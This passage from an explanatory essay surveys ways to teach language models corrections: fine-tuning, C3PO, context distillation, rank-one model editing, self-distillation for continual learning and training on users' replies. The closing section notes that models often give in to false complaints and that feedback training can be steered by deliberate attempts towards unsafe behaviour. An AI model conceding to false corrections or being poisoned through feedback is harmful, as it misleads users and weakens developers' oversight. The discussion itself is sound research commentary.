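This result fits Tsui's finding that ordinary training examples rarely contain a mistake and its correction. But it covers only one kind of error in artificial problems, and SCoRe improved self-correction in a model that had already finished pretraining. The timing may matter less than whether the model practises on mistakes like its own.

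### Teaching one rule from one complaint

None of this would teach a model the programmer's rule. To do that by supervised fine-tuning, a developer needs a request *x* and a good output *y*. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

loss = −log p(*y* | *x*, θ)

Here *x* could be the request to fix the date bug, and *y* could be a record in which the agent fixes the bug, deletes `date_test.py` and reports that it has removed its temporary files. The loss falls as the model assigns this record a higher probability.

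Several lessons fit the record equally well. The model could learn to end its reports with a sentence about removing temporary files, to delete files called `date_test.py`, or to delete every file with "test" in its name. It may learn the wording more readily than the deletion, because the loss adds up over tokens and a closing paragraph contains many more of them than a delete command. Training on the same record a hundred times would make the model more likely to reproduce it, but would not show which lesson the programmer meant.

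Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied a very similar problem. They took 100 pieces of feedback, each of which applied only in some situations, such as a request not to use emojis in emails to one's boss. Their method, C3PO, turns each piece into a set of training examples:

1. GPT-4 writes requests to which the feedback applies.
2. It writes others that look related but to which the feedback doesn't apply, and the software adds unrelated requests from an existing collection.
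3. The model answers all of them. Where the feedback applies, it also revises its answer to follow it.
4. Training makes the revised answers more likely than the originals where the feedback applies, and keeps the original answers everywhere else.

For the programmer's rule, the second step might produce a request to write permanent tests for the search box. The model learns from examples like this that the rule doesn't apply to every file with "test" in its name.

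The table shows results for Mistral 7B, a small and now old model. The first score measures how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied. The second measures how much the model's behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply. An ideal method would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

| How the model received the feedback | Improvement where it applies | Change where it doesn't |
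|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| In the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Context distillation | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Context distillation, with examples where it doesn't apply | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Training on pairs of original and revised answers alone | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

C3PO had the best balance, but it needed 960 related and 960 unrelated requests for each sentence of feedback. When the researchers trained on the same pairs of answers without those extra requests, the model followed the feedback less well, and its behaviour changed much more where the feedback didn't apply. Even when the rule was in the prompt, the model applied it too broadly, though a current model would probably be better than Mistral 7B at judging where the rule applies.

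Context distillation, the third method in the table, moves a rule from the context into the weights. The model answers many requests with the rule in its context. Developers then remove the rule and train the model to give the same answers without it. In the programmer's case, the model would learn to behave as if her note were always there.

A model trained this way also copies the failures. If the agent forgets to clean up in three tasks out of ten with the rule in its context, the training examples will include those three failures. A developer could first run the automatic checks on the answers and discard the failures. But the result still depends on how well the model follows a rule in its context, and models often break such rules.

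### Editing a single fact

Suppose the programmer corrects a fact instead of a habit. The agent has been treating the website's stored dates as local time, and she tells it that they are in UTC. Model editing methods are designed to change a single fact like this without retraining the model. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) explains that these methods usually treat facts as separate items stored in particular multilayer perceptron layers, the parts of the network that process each token separately.

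Part of such a layer multiplies its input by a matrix *W*. Let **k** be the input that represents the subject, here the website's stored dates, and let **v** be an output that would lead the model to say "UTC". In its simplest form, the edit is

*W*′ = *W* + (**v** − *W***k**)**k**ᵀ / (**k**ᵀ**k**)

Multiplying *W*′ by **k** gives exactly **v**. For any other input **m**, the output changes in proportion to **k** · **m**, so it stays the same if **k** · **m** is zero and changes a lot if **m** is similar to **k**. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) uses a more careful version of this change.

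The formula suggests that editing one fact will also change others that the network represents similarly, whether or not they are logically related. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found this in real models, where an edit could spread to unrelated or even contradictory facts if they were stored in similar weights.

Researchers usually test whether an edited model gives the new answer to the original question, gives it when the question is reworded, and keeps its answers about other things the same. Many studies have scored these answers too generously by using teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer while the model predicts each next one. If the model gets the first word wrong, the scorer replaces it with the correct one, and the model can still get credit for the rest. When *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) let models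 write their answers unaided, the scores of every editing method fell, and those of the weaker methods fell the most.

A model that answers the edited question correctly may still be unable to use the fact. *SUIT* (2025) tested three editing methods on 100 edits about well-known subjects. The edited models correctly answered 19–26% of questions about logical consequences. On questions that combined the new fact with another one, they got 26–50% right on one type and none on the other.

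One reason, given in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is that a two-step question may need the edited fact late in processing, after the signal has passed the edited layer. Repeating the edit in more than one layer raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points, a 96% increase, so accuracy after a single edit must have been only about 16%. The repeated edits also made the model's writing less natural and changed more of its other answers. The programmer's agent could similarly answer "UTC" when asked and still write code for the search box that treats the dates as local time.

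Making many edits used to severely damage a model. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) applied 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model in 20 rounds, using the method MEMIT. The edits and the model's general language ability both deteriorated rapidly after about 1,000 edits and had almost completely collapsed by the end. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) found that four older methods brought general ability close to zero within about 4,000 edits, while its own method avoided collapse through all 20,877 edits.

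*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that some recent editing methods preserved language understanding after 10,000 edits, although others damaged it within a few hundred. Repeated editing therefore no longer has to damage a model, but these tests mostly used isolated facts. A rule such as "remove your temporary files before you report" doesn't pair a subject with an answer that an edit could replace, so model editing is a poor fit for most complaints about how an agent works.

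*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), an early test, found that simply putting the new fact in the context worked best.

### Learning new things without forgetting old ones

Fine-tuning can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages older abilities. Fine-tuning can even make a model worse at the task it is being trained on. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight reasoning model on medical questions with short answers. Its accuracy on such questions fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, apparently because the short answers taught it to reason less.

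Continual learning is the attempt to keep adding skills or knowledge without this damage. Shenfeld and colleagues use a form of context distillation in which the same model is both student and teacher. The student is given only the request, while the teacher is also given a good example answer. The student writes a reply, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. The model therefore learns from the replies it tends to write, including the bad ones, and the teacher's replies stay fairly close to the model's usual style.

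With this method, accuracy on the medical questions rose to 43.7%. In another test, a single model learned three skills in turn (answering chemistry questions, using software tools and reasoning about medicine) and kept each one while learning the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model got worse at each skill as soon as it began training on another.

In the experiment most relevant to corrections, researchers taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. Some test questions were directly about the disasters. Others didn't mention them but required knowing about them, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025.

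| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, with the right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

The 98% is much better than the results for model editing on implied facts, although the questions were different. The last row shows that the article itself worked slightly better than training, provided somebody supplied the right one.

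Self-distillation needs a model that is good at learning from its context. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but better by four points at 7 billion and by seven at 14 billion. It took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. The student also sometimes copied phrases that made sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text" when the student had been given no text. A model trained on the programmer's complaint might similarly write that it had cleaned up "as you asked" to users who had not asked.

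Later papers report less favorable results on forgetting. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a related method caused less forgetting than fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. But *iSDFT* (2026) cites work in which self-distillation increased forgetting, so training a model on its own replies isn't enough to prevent it. Even Shenfeld and colleagues still found some forgetting.

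A different approach limits which weights can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), the model has memory layers with many separate slots, and each input uses only a few. Training changes the slots that the new material uses heavily and other text uses rarely. On factual questions, this gave a better balance of learning and forgetting than changing all the weights or training a small adapter. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds such layers to pretrained models. These models forgot little, while full fine-tuning taught the models little and severely damaged their mathematical reasoning. Both results concern mainly facts, so they don't show that a rule about behaviour would carry over to new tasks.

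### Learning from users' replies

The closest work to the programmer's situation trains directly on what users write next. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare how likely each token of a model's reply was before the user's response with how likely it would have been if the model had seen that response in advance:

signal = log [p(token | request, user's response) / p(token | request)]

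For simplicity, the formula omits the earlier tokens of the reply, although both probabilities also depend on them. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains. If a word in that sentence had a probability of 0.4 without the complaint and 0.1 with it, its signal is log(0.1/0.4), or about −1.4, and training makes the word less likely. An unrelated message, such as a new arithmetic question, barely changes the probabilities, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

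The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3 8B improved slightly on all five main tests, for example from 83.9% to 85.0% at following precise instructions. Qwen3 4B gained more on a general chat test (37.9% to 46.1%) but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard problems, mostly mathematics and coding. The tests differed from the training conversations, so some of the improvement carried over to new tasks, but the gains were mostly modest.

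They also trained models for individual simulated users. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual summaries, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time. When the user's taste reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Another model learned three compatible preferences one after another, over 500 interactions each, and kept the earlier ones.

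This is good evidence that user responses can change a model's later behaviour with nothing saved in the context, but the result is still far from learning a rule after one complaint. The preferences were about style and applied to every reply, so the model never had to determine when a rule applied. The same model also simulated the user and acted as the judge.

### Cost, delay and whose corrections count

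A developer who wants to act on the programmer's complaint has roughly three places to put it.

| Where the correction goes | Delay | How to undo it | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A note loaded into the context | Until the next session | Delete the note | The programmer |
| A separate adapter for her | About eight minutes for one lesson in Self-Direction, on one powerful chip | Detach the adapter | Her, if the software attaches it only for her |
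| The shared weights | Five hours at the fastest for Cursor, more often weeks or months | Restore the old weights or train the model again | Every user |

Training a rule into the model frees the context that a note would take up in every task. For one short rule, that space is too small to justify making hundreds of examples and testing the new weights for damage. Training makes more sense for a correction that many users need.

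Adapters are easier to undo than changes to the shared weights, because restoring old shared weights to remove one bad correction also removes everything else the model has learned since. Stephan and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each piece of feedback and found that adding two together worked about as well as using each alone. They tested only ten pairs, so dozens of rules might still interfere with one another.

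A shared model also can't satisfy users who want opposite things. Some programmers want the agent to delete its test scripts, and others want it to keep them. If the developer trains the model on complaints about leftover files, the complaints will start to come from the programmers who want the scripts kept, because satisfied users have little reason to write.

Many corrections are wrong, and learning from users' replies doesn't guard against them. The training signal comes from how the model would answer after reading the user's response. If the model would give in to a false complaint, as most models did in the climate test, training builds that concession into the weights, and other people will get the wrong answer without having complained. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from a deliberate attempt to steer the model towards unsafe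 behaviour.

Before changing a shared model, developers therefore need evidence beyond the complaint, such as a failed test or the same correction from many unconnected users. Corrections from other users might support the programmer's rule, but only in a narrower form that makes exceptions for logs and tests a user wants to keep.
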